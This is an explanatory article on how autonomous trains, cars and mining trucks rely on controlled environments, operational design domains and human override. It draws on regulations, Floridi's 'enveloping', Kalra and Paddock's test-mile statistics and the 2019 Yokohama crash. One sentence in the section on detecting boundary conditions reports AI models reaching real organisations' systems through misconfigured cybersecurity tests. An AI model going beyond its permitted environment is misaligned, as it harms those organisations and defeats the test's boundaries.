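# Controlled environments and human override in autonomous systems

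## What are a controlled environment and a human override?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts on a task for a period without continuous human control. Trains, mine trucks, factory robots, aircraft and cars can work this way, some for a few minutes at a time and some all day. Two safeguards recur across these systems. A controlled environment is a setting that people have altered or policed to reduce unplanned events, such as a fenced track or a closed mine. A human override is a person's power to stop the machine, correct it or take control from it, whether or not the machine has signalled for help.

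A driverless metro runs in a more controlled environment than a driverless taxi. On Sydney's fully automated network, platform doors keep people and objects away from the edge, and the signalling system controls the trains in the tunnels and at the platforms (Sydney Metro, 2025). Converting an old surface railway takes more work. One such conversion in Sydney covers about 15 km of track at ground level, where trespassing was so common that *Sydney Metro transforming the city for generations to come* (Rail Engineer) listed fencing and intrusion detection among the measures the line would need. Trains on a system like this can run without any operating staff on board, which UITP, the international association of public transport, calls Grade of Automation 4.

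The driverless taxi works on ordinary streets that are not fenced off. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, name two services as the outstanding examples so far: Alphabet's Waymo, which carries passengers in cities in the western United States, and Baidu's Apollo in China. The company controls only where and when its cars go, and a cyclist, a badly parked van or a hole in the road can turn up on any trip. The metro's builders cleared its surroundings so that it would not need a driver, while the taxi company put its effort into the car instead.

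### Conditions, boundaries and surroundings

The taxi company can choose its conditions. An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions (places, roads, weather, speeds, times) for which engineers designed an automated system. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation from the engineers' association SAE International. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition, which covers "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The European Union put nearly the same words into law in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), its approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

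An operational design domain (ODD) can include traffic conditions as well as location. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, iTeh Standards' international edition of J3016, gives the example of a feature that drives the car in dense traffic on a controlled-access freeway. When the traffic clears, the car is outside the feature's ODD even though it is still on the freeway.

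A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that the vehicle's software will not let it cross. It enforces only the geographical part of an ODD. Fog banks, flash ice and objects on the roadway can all appear inside the boundary, and all three are on Kröger and Brettin's list of nearly 30 reasons why an automated car may have to stop itself. A geofence also depends on the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which can be wrong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules for cars that park themselves to address this problem. If a temporary location error makes a car appear to have left its ODD, the regulation lets it continue once the system has confirmed that it is still inside.

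A controlled environment removes hazards from a machine's surroundings, which an ODD or a geofence does not do. For example, a fence along a railway keeps most trespassers off the track, whereas an ODD only records that the train needs a track without trespassers. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this adaptation of the surroundings to a machine's limited abilities "enveloping". The change need not be a barrier. When the Danish Ministry of Transport studied running the S-trains, Copenhagen's suburban railway, without drivers, the plan included a monitoring system that would take over part of the driver's job by detecting things on the track and, if necessary, triggering an emergency stop.

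In practice the three overlap, which is probably why people confuse them. A freeway with controlled access is a partly controlled environment that was built for human drivers, and the traffic-jam feature uses it. A car park for self-parking cars can have all three: the manufacturer states the conditions, including a top speed that the Commission caps at 30 km/h, the software keeps the car within them, and the building may contain position markers and sensors for the system to use. The 2026 rules also require an operating manual with a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD, presumably because a new ramp or a moved wall could mean the building no longer matches what the designers assumed.

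The difference matters most when somebody has to show that the machine is safe. Under the University of York's guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot show enough of this may have to narrow the conditions further. A railway can also build a fence, so that the train no longer has to detect the hazards the fence keeps out. It is much less clear how far physical barriers could replace detection on a public road.

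### What the person can do, and how quickly

In everyday use, "human override" can mean a driver with both hands near the wheel or someone in an office several kilometres away who can click "yes". These arrangements differ in how much the person can do and how soon they can do it.

Under continuous supervision, a person watches the machine the whole time and corrects it at once. For example, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes on ordinary streets, but the driver remains responsible throughout. UN rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, treat such systems as support for the driver, not a replacement. Only an automated driving system, which can perform the whole driving task within its ODD, may let the driver disengage from that task. Driver assistance must also disengage promptly; in the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, it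 does so immediately when the driver wants it to.

A person who takes over on request has less to do for most of the trip but more to do at the moment of the request. They may stop watching the road but must stay receptive to the system's signal and take control when it comes. J3016 allows for a delay by having the system keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

Override at will means that a person who decides something is wrong can act without being asked to. Designers grant this power to very different degrees, and a steering wheel within reach does not guarantee it. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a vehicle that has both a manual and a fully automated mode may switch between them only while it is standing still. The later rules for self-parking cars require tests of override from outside and inside the car, but when someone inside touches the controls,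 the car is to continue according to the manufacturer's declared strategy. On the Copenhagen Metro, stewards who travel among the passengers can drive the trains manually if needed, according to its operator Metro Service. If a train has no steward aboard, one has to reach it first.

The important distinction in remote human help is between advising a vehicle and driving it. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated vehicle that comes to a construction site it cannot get through alone. Under remote assistance, a distant person sends information or advice, such as a few waypoints set with a mouse, and the vehicle continues to steer and brake for itself. They cite Waymo and Zoox, another American robotaxi company, as examples. Under remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates, often with a wheel and pedals at an operator station, as at the companies Vay and Elmo. A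 remote driver has to act in real time over a wireless link, so a delay or a dropped connection takes away their control of the vehicle, whereas someone advising a stationary car can usually wait.

EU law allows a remote operator to advise the fully automated vehicles it covers, but not to drive them. Under the 2022 regulation, this "remote intervention operator" may order the vehicle to begin a stop, confirm a manoeuvre the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still, or, after a stop, have it move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

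An emergency stop gives a person only one command. On a factory machine, this is typically a red button that halts dangerous motion as fast as the machine safely can. In the EU, an operator may order an automated vehicle to stop, but this is slower because the automated system performs the manoeuvre itself and has to deal with traffic on the way. Both commands can prevent a collision, but neither gets a vehicle around an obstacle.

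### Who responds when the automation fails

An override is a power that somebody holds, while a fallback is whatever takes over when the automated system fails or leaves its ODD, whether a person or the machine itself. J3016 treats fallback as a separate function from driving, so a system that drives well inside its ODD may still be unable to handle its own failure. A person may also hold an override without being the fallback, if they can stop the machine but have no duty to take over when it fails.

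A minimal risk manoeuvre is an automatic action, usually a controlled stop, that a vehicle takes to try to reduce risk when it cannot continue. Brettin and colleagues don't count a stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle makes it without analysing its surroundings. They point out that such a stop might end well, but so might any other manoeuvre.

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that the manoeuvre is meant to reach. J3016 allows the vehicle to stop in its own lane, pull out of traffic or return to its depot. Under draft UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manoeuvre is expected to end with the vehicle fully stopped and its parking brake applied. The guidance gives stopping in lane as one acceptable example.

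A safe state is a state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. The EU regulation defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Kröger and Brettin stress that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state, because the least risky option available, such as stopping just past a blind bend, may still be dangerous.

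These definitions may soon apply well beyond Europe. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so the draft is not yet in force.

SAE's levels of driving automation are easiest to understand as an answer to one question, namely who must respond when the automation fails:

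- At Level 2, the driver must respond, immediately, having supervised all along.
- At Level 3, a "fallback-ready user" must respond after the system issues a request. If that person does nothing, the vehicle may bring itself to a stop in its lane as a last resort.
- At Level 4, the system must respond by reaching a minimal risk condition without help. Its designers may even prevent a person from taking over, if they think that this lowers the risk of a crash.

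Some Level 3 cars can also stop themselves when the shoulder alongside is free, but they remain at Level 3 because the system cannot guarantee the stop in every case that calls for one. The levels describe roles rather than behaviour. In the iTeh Standards text, a driver who fails to watch the road while the car controls its own speed "still has the role of driver". Evidence beyond the level is therefore needed to judge whether the person who should respond will do so in time.

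### Two safeguards, four combinations

A system can have a controlled environment without a human override, or the reverse. The table below sorts four real systems by how tightly people control the surroundings and whether a person is in place to take control of the machine's movement within seconds.

| | A person can intervene in real time | No person is in place to intervene in real time |
|---|---|---|
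| **Tightly controlled environment** | London's Victoria line: trains run automatically between stations, with a driver in the cab | Sydney Metro: trains run behind platform doors, with no driver needed on board |
| **Loosely controlled environment** | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised): the driver watches and can take the wheel | Waymo's driverless taxi: remote staff advise, and the car keeps driving |

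The right-hand column needs a caveat, because people do watch both of those systems. Before the network's 2024 extension, Sydney Metro described a control centre with more than 200 cameras feeding 100 screens, for a line with 22 trains. A controller may well be able to halt a train, and someone qualified to drive it may happen to be on board. The table uses "intervene" more strictly, to mean taking over the movement as it happens, and a Sydney train does not depend on anyone doing that to run safely.

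The Victoria line and the Sydney Metro both run on closed track, but only the Victoria line keeps a driver at the controls. Tesla's system and Waymo's taxi both use open streets, and only Tesla's has a driver. If the Waymo example holds up under scrutiny, a machine can apparently operate with neither a closed track nor a driver, at least in some cities and some weather. If it does not, a system that lacks one of these safeguards needs the other. The questions to ask of any autonomous system are therefore whether it needs a constrained environment and whether it needs a person.

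## Why is autonomy said to need a controlled environment?

People have given at least three arguments that autonomous systems need a controlled environment. One is that machines can cope with only a narrow range of situations. An older one, from control theory, is that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it meets. A third is that a developer may be unable to show that a machine is safe in conditions it rarely encounters. These arguments are independent of each other and support slightly different conclusions. If machines cope badly with surprises, that is a reason to fence off the areas where they work, but a lack of evidence about their safety in snow may only be a reason to keep them indoors when it snows.

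### What machines can cope with

The argument from competence runs as follows:

1. A machine does its task well only within a limited range of situations.
2. Ordinary streets, kitchens and fields keep producing situations outside that range.
3. It is usually easier to change the surroundings than to widen the range.

The conclusion is that a machine will mostly succeed where somebody has fitted the surroundings to it.

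Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, calls this fitting "enveloping". He took the word from robotics, where an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher comes with its envelope built in, and a factory builds one around its robots. Similarly, he claimed that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had become more suitable for them, and that engineers had not produced anything like human intelligence.

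The dishwasher became Floridi's standard example. In *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2015) wrote, "We do not build robots that wash dishes like us". The philosopher Scott Robbins, who builds on Floridi's work, writes in *AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) that such a robot might scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. A dishwasher doesn't have to make these decisions because it is a waterproof box that sprays whatever is inside it, and a person chooses what goes in.

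*What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) separates complexity from difficulty to explain why it should be easier to change the surroundings. A task is complex if it takes many steps or a lot of memory, and difficult if it takes a lot of skill. Tying shoelaces is simple but difficult, washing dishes is complex but easy, and ironing shirts is both complex and difficult. Computers handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so Floridi expects engineers to succeed by turning difficult tasks into complex ones, mainly by redesigning the place where the task is done. For ironing, he expects boxes that take in wrinkled clothes and deliver ironed ones. He doubts that homes will fill with robots like TEO, a humanoid from a Madrid university that can iron a shirt once somebody has put it on the board.

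Floridi applies this to transport as well. He finds a self-driving airport shuttle plausible because an airport already controls most of what happens on its roads. He doesn't find a self-driving school bus plausible in his village, where the driver has to manage in snow and on country roads without satellite coverage.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reaches a similar conclusion, which he calls the stable-world principle, from his research on decision-making. In *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about his 2022 book, he explains that algorithms do much better than people at well-defined tasks that don't change unexpectedly, such as chess, but do badly when the future is uncertain or human behaviour is involved.

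One of Gigerenzer's examples, in Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, is Google's attempt between 2007 and 2015 to predict the spread of flu from people's searches. Google's engineers tested 450 million algorithms. The one they chose had learned from past data that flu is a winter illness, and it missed the swine flu outbreak in the summer of 2009. Gigerenzer and his colleagues tried a much simpler rule that used the latest available figure for flu-related doctor visits as the next week's forecast. He reports that this rule beat Google's algorithm over the eight years.

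The flu result favours simple models over complex ones in a changing world, but it doesn't show that a person would beat a machine there, because the winning rule is itself an algorithm and very easy to program. Driving also gives much faster feedback than flu forecasting. A flu forecast has to be right a week ahead, whereas a car can observe a cyclist again a fraction of a second later and correct its estimate. The stable-world principle is probably weaker for tasks with such quick feedback.

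Gigerenzer nevertheless applies it to cars. He predicts that nobody will build a Level 5 car, which would drive safely in the full range of conditions without human backup. He expects Level 4 cars in restricted areas, where they would need a stable environment and more predictable people, and he thinks people may eventually lose the right to drive. The notes to a later interview, El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, give much the same forecast, with changes to infrastructure. His prediction about restricted areas fits the evidence so far, since Waymo's taxis run only in areas the company has chosen. However, they share those streets with human drivers and pedestrians whose behavior has not been made more predictable.

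Those taxis also illustrate the main objection to the argument from competence, that the range of situations a machine can handle isn't fixed. A system that learns from data may generalise to situations its designers never listed. Floridi accepts the general point in the 2019 article, where he writes that more sophisticated machines need less enveloping and describes the choice between the two as a trade-off. If so, the argument shows only that a machine with a given level of ability needs some amount of control, which falls as the machine improves, and not that autonomy as such needs a controlled environment.

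Some of the older evidence on how well learned systems generalise was discouraging. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) records a talk in which the engineer Mary Cummings showed that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a vision system read it as a speed-limit sign. Researchers had chosen the pattern of tape to fool the system, so this is weaker evidence about how it would read a sign covered in ordinary dirt. Machine vision has also changed a great deal since 2018, and the safety records of driverless taxis on open streets are a better test of how well learned systems generalise.

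Floridi could reply that the taxis do have an envelope that is hard to see. His 2015 chapter counts tags, sensors, satellites and accumulated data as enveloping, alongside physical changes. On that view, a taxi that relies on satellite positioning and a detailed map is already driving in enveloped surroundings. This reply preserves the argument but makes it much weaker, because a map can't stop a child from running into the road and so doesn't control the environment as a fence does. Even if machines need enveloping in this broad sense, that gives no particular reason to close a street.

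### Disturbances and responses

The argument from control theory goes back to W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He set out his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), using "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable possibilities. A regulator, such as a thermostat or a driver, selects from its available responses to keep the outcome acceptable despite various disturbances.

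Suppose the regulator has only 3 responses to 12 possible disturbances, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. At least one response must then be used for 4 or more disturbances, so there will be at least 4 different outcomes. In general, with $D$ disturbances and $R$ responses, there will be at least $D/R$ different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator needs as many responses as disturbances.

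Engineers can therefore reduce the disturbances, as platform doors do, or add responses. Better software adds responses, and so does a person, who might follow a police officer's hand signals or get out and drag a branch off the road.

Cummings made a related argument. She ranked tasks from skills through rules and knowledge up to expertise, and argued that engineers can automate skills fairly easily if they have good sensors. Expertise is much harder to automate, especially when uncertainty is high. She concluded that people have to be involved wherever uncertainty is likely. She also mentioned an approach at Aurora Flight Sciences that would give the dull work to a robot and bring a person in when uncertainty is greatest.

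Ashby's law explains why people so often treat a fence and a standby driver as alternatives, because both close the gap between the disturbances a machine faces and the responses it has. The law doesn't show that autonomy needs a controlled environment, since it leaves open who supplies the missing responses, and a good enough machine could supply them all itself.

The law can also make the gap look bigger than it is, because it assumes that each disturbance needs its own response. On a road this is often false, and thousands of different events may need only a modest number of responses. A car can brake for a child, a dog or a fallen ladder and avoid a collision in all three cases. The disturbances that matter are those that the usual responses don't handle, such as a stalled car on a level crossing, where stopping is the wrong thing to do.

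Another objection is that people also fail when conditions are hard or unfamiliar. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, notes that bad weather and complex surroundings challenge human drivers as well as automated ones. It cites official American figures in which human error causes more than 90% of crashes and alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal ones. Most of those drivers were presumably on ordinary roads, driving as they had many times before.

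Cummings's own evidence is mixed too. She described a small experiment in which people controlled a drone either directly or by supervising a computer. Supervising helped under normal conditions. When a simulated accident raised the uncertainty, supervising could slow people down, although they did no worse than with manual control. A person adds possible responses, but this helps only if the person picks a suitable one in time.

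### How many miles would prove it?

The argument from proof applies even to a machine that drives well. It rests on the premises that operators shouldn't run a machine in conditions where nobody has shown it to be safe enough, and that showing this from experience takes a great deal of driving in those conditions. When the conditions are rare, operators may be unable to do enough driving, in which case they should keep the machine out of them.

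Kalra and Paddock worked out how much driving it would take. Their main result is easy to derive. Suppose that deaths occur at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability that a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. A developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below some benchmark $\lambda_0$ has to drive far enough that a fleet exactly at the benchmark would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

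$$e^{-\lambda_0 n} \le 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda_0} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda_0}$$

The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so $\lambda_0$ is $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $n$ is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used a binomial formula, which treats each mile as a separate trial, but the answer is practically the same at such low rates. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

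This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the developer would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

Some conditions make up only 1% of driving, such as heavy snow in a region that rarely gets it. The same formula requires 275 million miles in snow, so a fleet that meets snow 1% of the time has to drive 27.5 billion miles in total. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would take more than 1,250 years to do that. If the operator excludes snow from the ODD, it no longer has to show how well the cars drive in snow, so it doesn't need the 27.5 billion miles. It still needs the 275 million miles for everything else.

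Snow needs evidence of its own because an overall record of 275 million miles would include only 2.75 million miles of snow. A clean record over that distance rules out only death rates above about 109 per 100 million miles, 100 times the benchmark. A car could be 50 times as deadly as the benchmark in snow and half as deadly elsewhere, and still average slightly better than the benchmark. A government that cares only about total deaths could accept that average, but someone deciding whether to get into the car on a snowy evening probably shouldn't.

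The argument is much stronger for deaths than for lesser harms. American drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the minimum for injuries is only 3.9 million miles, and testing a condition found in 1% of driving would take 390 million. Fleet size also makes a large difference. On the same schedule, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks and 27.5 billion in about twelve and a half years. A company could also send its test cars wherever it is snowing, which would reduce the miles needed.

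Restricting a car to easy conditions can also make its safety harder to demonstrate, because human drivers are safer in those conditions too. The figure of 1.09 is an average over all American roads and all weather, and Kalra and Paddock note that a car with a restricted ODD needs a different human benchmark. If people die half as often per mile on dry city streets, a car that only drives there needs 550 million miles without a death, twice as many as before.

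Test miles are rarely the only evidence of safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking abundant precautions, so the realistic question is how much the miles add to the confidence developers already had. This seems right, and that earlier confidence can reduce the distance required. How much it helps in a rare condition depends on whether the earlier evidence covers that condition. A simulator's results for snow, for example, depend on how accurately it models snow. The contributor still finds the best-case calculation a useful check, because people keep claiming high levels of safety from far too little evidence. Even the best case assumes that nothing relevant changes while the miles add up, and a major software update might break that assumption.

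A mathematical proof of correctness would avoid the need for so many test miles, but it may not be available for a machine that operates on open streets. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (Floridi, 2025) suggests that AI systems can't have both provable certainty and a broad range of inputs. Programs that follow explicit logical rules can come with proofs, but only for narrow and fully formalised inputs. Generative models take in far more kinds of data and, if the conjecture is true, will always have some probability of error. The conjecture is still open, and even a proof of it might have limited consequences for cars, because a car can be safe enough without being infallible.

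The argument from proof supports a narrower operational design domain (ODD), which doesn't necessarily require a controlled environment. A taxi company can keep its cars in the depot when it snows without altering any streets. The argument supports controlling the environment, for example with fences, only when the operator can't avoid a condition by choosing when and where to drive. One such condition is pedestrians stepping out without looking, which can happen on any trip.

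A narrower ODD also makes the University of York's requirement that the machine detect when its conditions no longer hold more important. If snow starts in the middle of a journey, the car has to detect it and get to safety while driving in a condition that its designers excluded. Detecting snow is far easier to test than driving in it. By the same statistics, about 300 snowfalls without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the car misses fewer than one in a hundred. But nobody can run this test for a condition they haven't thought of, and those may well be the conditions that matter most. A deliberate boundary can also fail. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its AI models had reached the real systems of three organisations from misconfigured tests.

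### From success to acceptability

Floridi's claim is about when machines succeed. Robbins turns it into a claim about when people should accept them. He starts from the fact that nobody can say exactly why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. Many people respond by demanding explanations, but Robbins thinks that this would rule out some very useful systems. If an algorithm recognises cancerous moles better than dermatologists do, he doesn't consider it a problem that it can't explain itself. He would accept an opaque machine as long as it has an envelope, and he lists five things that people need to know in order to build one:

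- The training data, because a mole detector that learned mostly from fair skin does poorly on darker skin.
- The inputs, by which he means the combined data from all of the machine's sensors.
- The functions, or what the machine is for, since otherwise nobody can test how well it works.
- The outputs, which include everything the machine is capable of doing. If a car can go at 200 mph, that is one of its outputs.
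- The boundaries, meaning the physical or virtual limits on the situations it will face, such as one floor of a home for a robot vacuum cleaner.

These five have to be judged together. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, could receive video from every security camera in the world and would still only produce a legal move in Go. A driverless car also faces an unlimited variety of inputs, but its outputs can kill people. Robbins therefore accepts unlimited inputs only where the outputs are harmless. He thinks it would be unethical to use a machine that can do serious harm if its envelope is too difficult to build, and he believes this is the case for driverless cars. He says his standard would have kept Tesla's Autopilot off the road.

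The obvious objection is that human drivers kill people too. Robbins mentions Elon Musk's accusation that opponents of autonomous cars are "killing people" by delaying a technology that will save lives. He replies that enveloped machines leave plenty of room for innovation, and that no calculation of benefits can remove the disturbing idea that a car might hit a pedestrian for unknown reasons. Neither point really answers the objection, because if a car without an envelope killed fewer people than human drivers do, his rule would still forbid it and more people would die. The European Union's approval rules take the other side by comparing an automated vehicle's risk with that of manual driving.

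Robbins's rule makes more sense when the record is too short for such a comparison, as it was when he wrote in 2019. But his evidence against driverless cars was mainly two fatal crashes in 2018, and one can infer very little about a death rate from two crashes without knowing how far the cars had driven. He makes a better point about a hypothetical robot that decides how urgently hospital patients need treatment. He concedes that it might do less harm than human staff, but showing this before anyone uses it would be nearly impossible. Kalra and Paddock describe the same problem for cars, and it becomes less serious as the record of real use grows.

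### Who has to adapt

A machine may need a controlled environment that people have good reasons to refuse. Robbins describes a fully enveloped road. Pedestrians and cyclists would have to stay off it, and so would human drivers, because they are unpredictable. Signs and lane markings would send signals to the cars, which could not leave the zone. People who couldn't afford a driverless car would have to put up with crumbling roads while the money went to enveloped ones. More speculatively, he imagines machines that detect people through implanted sensors and fail to detect anyone who has refused the implant.

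Floridi is more worried that people will adapt without deciding to. In 2011 he warned that technologies might shape our surroundings and require us to adjust, because that is sometimes the only way to make things work. His 2015 chapter compares technology and people to a married couple. Technology is the stubborn partner, who does more and more of the housework, and people are the adaptable partner, who grows lazier. The marriage lasts because everything in it comes to suit the stubborn partner.

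He also imagines people building houses with round walls and long-legged furniture to suit a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. He points out that most rooms are already square because of builders' tools and materials, such as circular saws and bricks. He wants people to notice these changes early enough to reject the worst ones, accept others knowingly, or design something better.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on who was already using the space. On a closed industrial site, the operator pays for the fence and employs many of the people who have to work around it. Few people object to a fence along a railway, because nobody had a right to walk on the track. But people already walk and cycle on city streets and cross them to reach the shops, and anyone who loses that use gets nothing in return unless they ride in the taxis.

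This objection doesn't show that machines can manage without a controlled environment. Driverless cars could need an empty street even if no city should empty one for them. Robbins wants people to know what the envelope would be before the machines arrive, so that they can still decide it isn't worth it. A city that decided this would have to do without the cars, or wait for cars that can drive safely around pedestrians.

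## How do metros, mines and factories run machines without a driver?

Driverless machines have been used longest on sites where the owners could keep the public out, such as metro tunnels, open-pit mines and factory floors. Engineers removed some hazards from these sites and automated much of the driver's work. People still do the rest, but rarely from a driver's seat.

### Metros

The rail industry ranks trains by Grade of Automation. At Grade 1, a driver runs the train while equipment enforces speed limits. At Grade 2, as on London's Victoria line, a driver still starts the train and deals with emergencies. At Grade 3, an attendant somewhere on board replaces the driver. At Grade 4, as on the Sydney Metro, trains run unattended.

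Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line, a rubber-tyred railway 10.8 km long, shows how Grade 4 works. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) describes its equipment. One system starts the train, holds its speed and stops it at the right spot along the platform. Another, automatic train protection, continuously compares the train's speed with the limit for that stretch of track and brakes if the train exceeds it. Gates along the platform edge open only when the train has stopped in the right place, and the ground equipment doesn't send a departure command until the gates and the train doors have closed.

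These devices deal with people falling off the platform, collisions between trains and excessive speed. A line without platform doors needs another way to detect a person on the track. Vancouver's SkyTrain, for instance, has sensors at its stations that stop approaching trains when something drops onto the rails.

Rolling Stock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*, citing UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, puts the world's Grade 4 metro lines at 1,686 km in 2023, or 9% of the length of all metro routes. About 50 projects under way would add 1,751 km, for a total of more than 3,400 km by 2030. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a study by the metro operator RATP Dev, gives a higher figure of over 2,300 km already in operation. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) counted 1,026 km and forecast that the length would triple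 by 2023. If that count is comparable with the 1,686 km figure, the length grew by about 64%. The 2030 forecast is probably best read as a list of what cities have planned.

The 9% also suggests that a closed track isn't enough to make an operator remove the driver. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) covers urban railways with an exclusive right-of-way, so the manned metros also run on track closed to the public. Converting one of them is expensive and slow because the operator has to replace the signalling, and often fit platform doors, while the line stays in use.

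On the Yokohama line, three dispatchers work in a control room. One watches the power supply and other facilities, and two watch the trains and stations on screens. They can operate the platform gates remotely, speak to passengers, and stop one train or all of them. Only three stations have staff. When a train fails between stations, somebody has to go to it, as the Copenhagen Metro's stewards do. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* covers staffing and emergency management alongside platform doors, which suggests that the group's member operators consider them part of the same job.

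### The train that left backwards

At 20:15 on 1 June 2019, a five-car train was due to leave Shin-Sugita, a terminus of the Yokohama line. It set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffer stop at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers on board, 12 of them seriously enough to need more than 30 days of treatment.

The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the crash to a single wire. Two wires controlled which way the motors turned. Current in the F wire meant outbound, and current in the R wire meant inbound. The F wire had probably been touching the rough edge of a steel part since the manufacturer built the car, and vibration gradually wore through its insulation. It broke during an outbound trip less than an hour before the accident. The train completed that trip normally because the motor controller kept the last direction it had received. The next trip was inbound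 and used the R wire, which still worked. At Shin-Sugita the system signaled outbound again, but neither wire carried current, so the controller stayed set to inbound.

The ground equipment could have caught the error if it had checked the signal the motors were receiving. Instead it relied on a separate wire, which selected the front end of the train and correctly indicated outbound. Nothing on the train could detect that it was rolling backwards in these circumstances. The train reached 25 km/h in about eight seconds. Designers had built the buffer stop for a 10 km/h impact, and because energy rises with the square of speed, the train hit it with about six times the energy they had allowed for.

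No part of the controlled environment had failed. The track was clear, no other train was near, and the gates had closed. A fence or a platform door can protect a machine from outside events but not from a fault inside it.

A driver who felt the train move the wrong way and braked after three seconds would probably have prevented the crash. If the train accelerated steadily, it was doing about 10 km/h by then and had roughly 20 metres left before the buffer. The dispatchers could not have stopped it in time, because they received no alarm before the departure and the first sign of trouble on their screens was the emergency brake coming on, within about a second of the train's stopping.

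The board similarly noted that the crew of a manned train can make an emergency stop when something abnormal happens, whereas an unattended train needs equipment to detect the abnormality. The specification for detecting backward movement on these trains had been based on ordinary railway vehicles and other transit systems, and the board thought it probable that nobody had studied the difference between manned and unmanned operation closely enough. The designers had probably removed the driver without listing everything a driver does. Noticing that the train is moving backward is easy to leave off such a list because no driver's manual would need to mention it.

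The company then changed the software so that the motors run only when exactly one of the two wires carries current, and the emergency brake comes on if the train moves when neither wire does. It also switched the ground equipment to the wires that the motors use. These changes are cheap, and if the same fault happens again, the train should stay at the platform.

The rescue still depended on station staff, who boarded three minutes after the crash. The train had moved, so its doors no longer lined up with the platform gates. The staff found that the first car's door faced the gate meant for the fourth car, opened that gate, and led the passengers out.

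### Mines

A mine is harder to seal than a metro tunnel because people have to keep going into it. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice for driverless trucks, loaders, drills and dozers, notes that planners may have to place facilities such as fuel stations, workshops and meal rooms within the autonomous area. People would then drive or walk in to use them.

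The code therefore concentrates on who may enter and how. It recommends separating the driverless fleet from manned vehicles where possible, and considering separate roads for light vehicles. Planners should decide where to put entrances and exits, control them, and protect the perimeter with barriers and signs. Inside, rules govern how driverless machines, manned machines and pedestrians interact. The hazards these controls remove are mostly other road users. A driverless truck that meets only known vehicles on surveyed roads also has much less to interpret.

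ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, uses the term "autonomous operating zone" for the area where machines may run in autonomous mode. The standard was still a draft when Western Australia wrote its code, and the code's working group held a joint workshop with the ISO committee in 2014 to keep the two consistent. Usually, a manned vehicle that enters the zone carries positioning and radio equipment so that the control system can locate it and keep the trucks away. An unequipped vehicle stays out, goes in under escort, or waits until a controller has shut down that part of the zone.

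Such a boundary is partly physical and partly a matter of permission. If someone drives through the gate in an unequipped pickup, the traffic system can't track it, and the only remaining protection is the trucks' own sensors. The code therefore calls for several layers of protection, including perception and collision avoidance, and lists "adherence to exclusion zones" under human factors. It also calls for operators to document every switch between autonomous and manned modes and to verify survey data. A mine's roads move as the digging moves, so the map can become wrong even when everyone follows the rules.

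Under the code, the machines should shut down to a safe condition if part of the system fails. This is much easier to achieve in a mine than on a motorway, because the operator can hold the rest of the traffic until somebody has dealt with the stopped truck.

The access rules also apply to rescuers in an emergency. Rescuers have to know which controls must be in place before they go in, and they may need an escort from the autonomous mining team. The procedures must include ways to isolate all or part of the area and to shut down the machines. In an ordinary mine, a driver who is first at the scene of an accident can stop and help, but here somebody must first make it safe to approach. This delay is a drawback of automation that is not included in a count of collisions.

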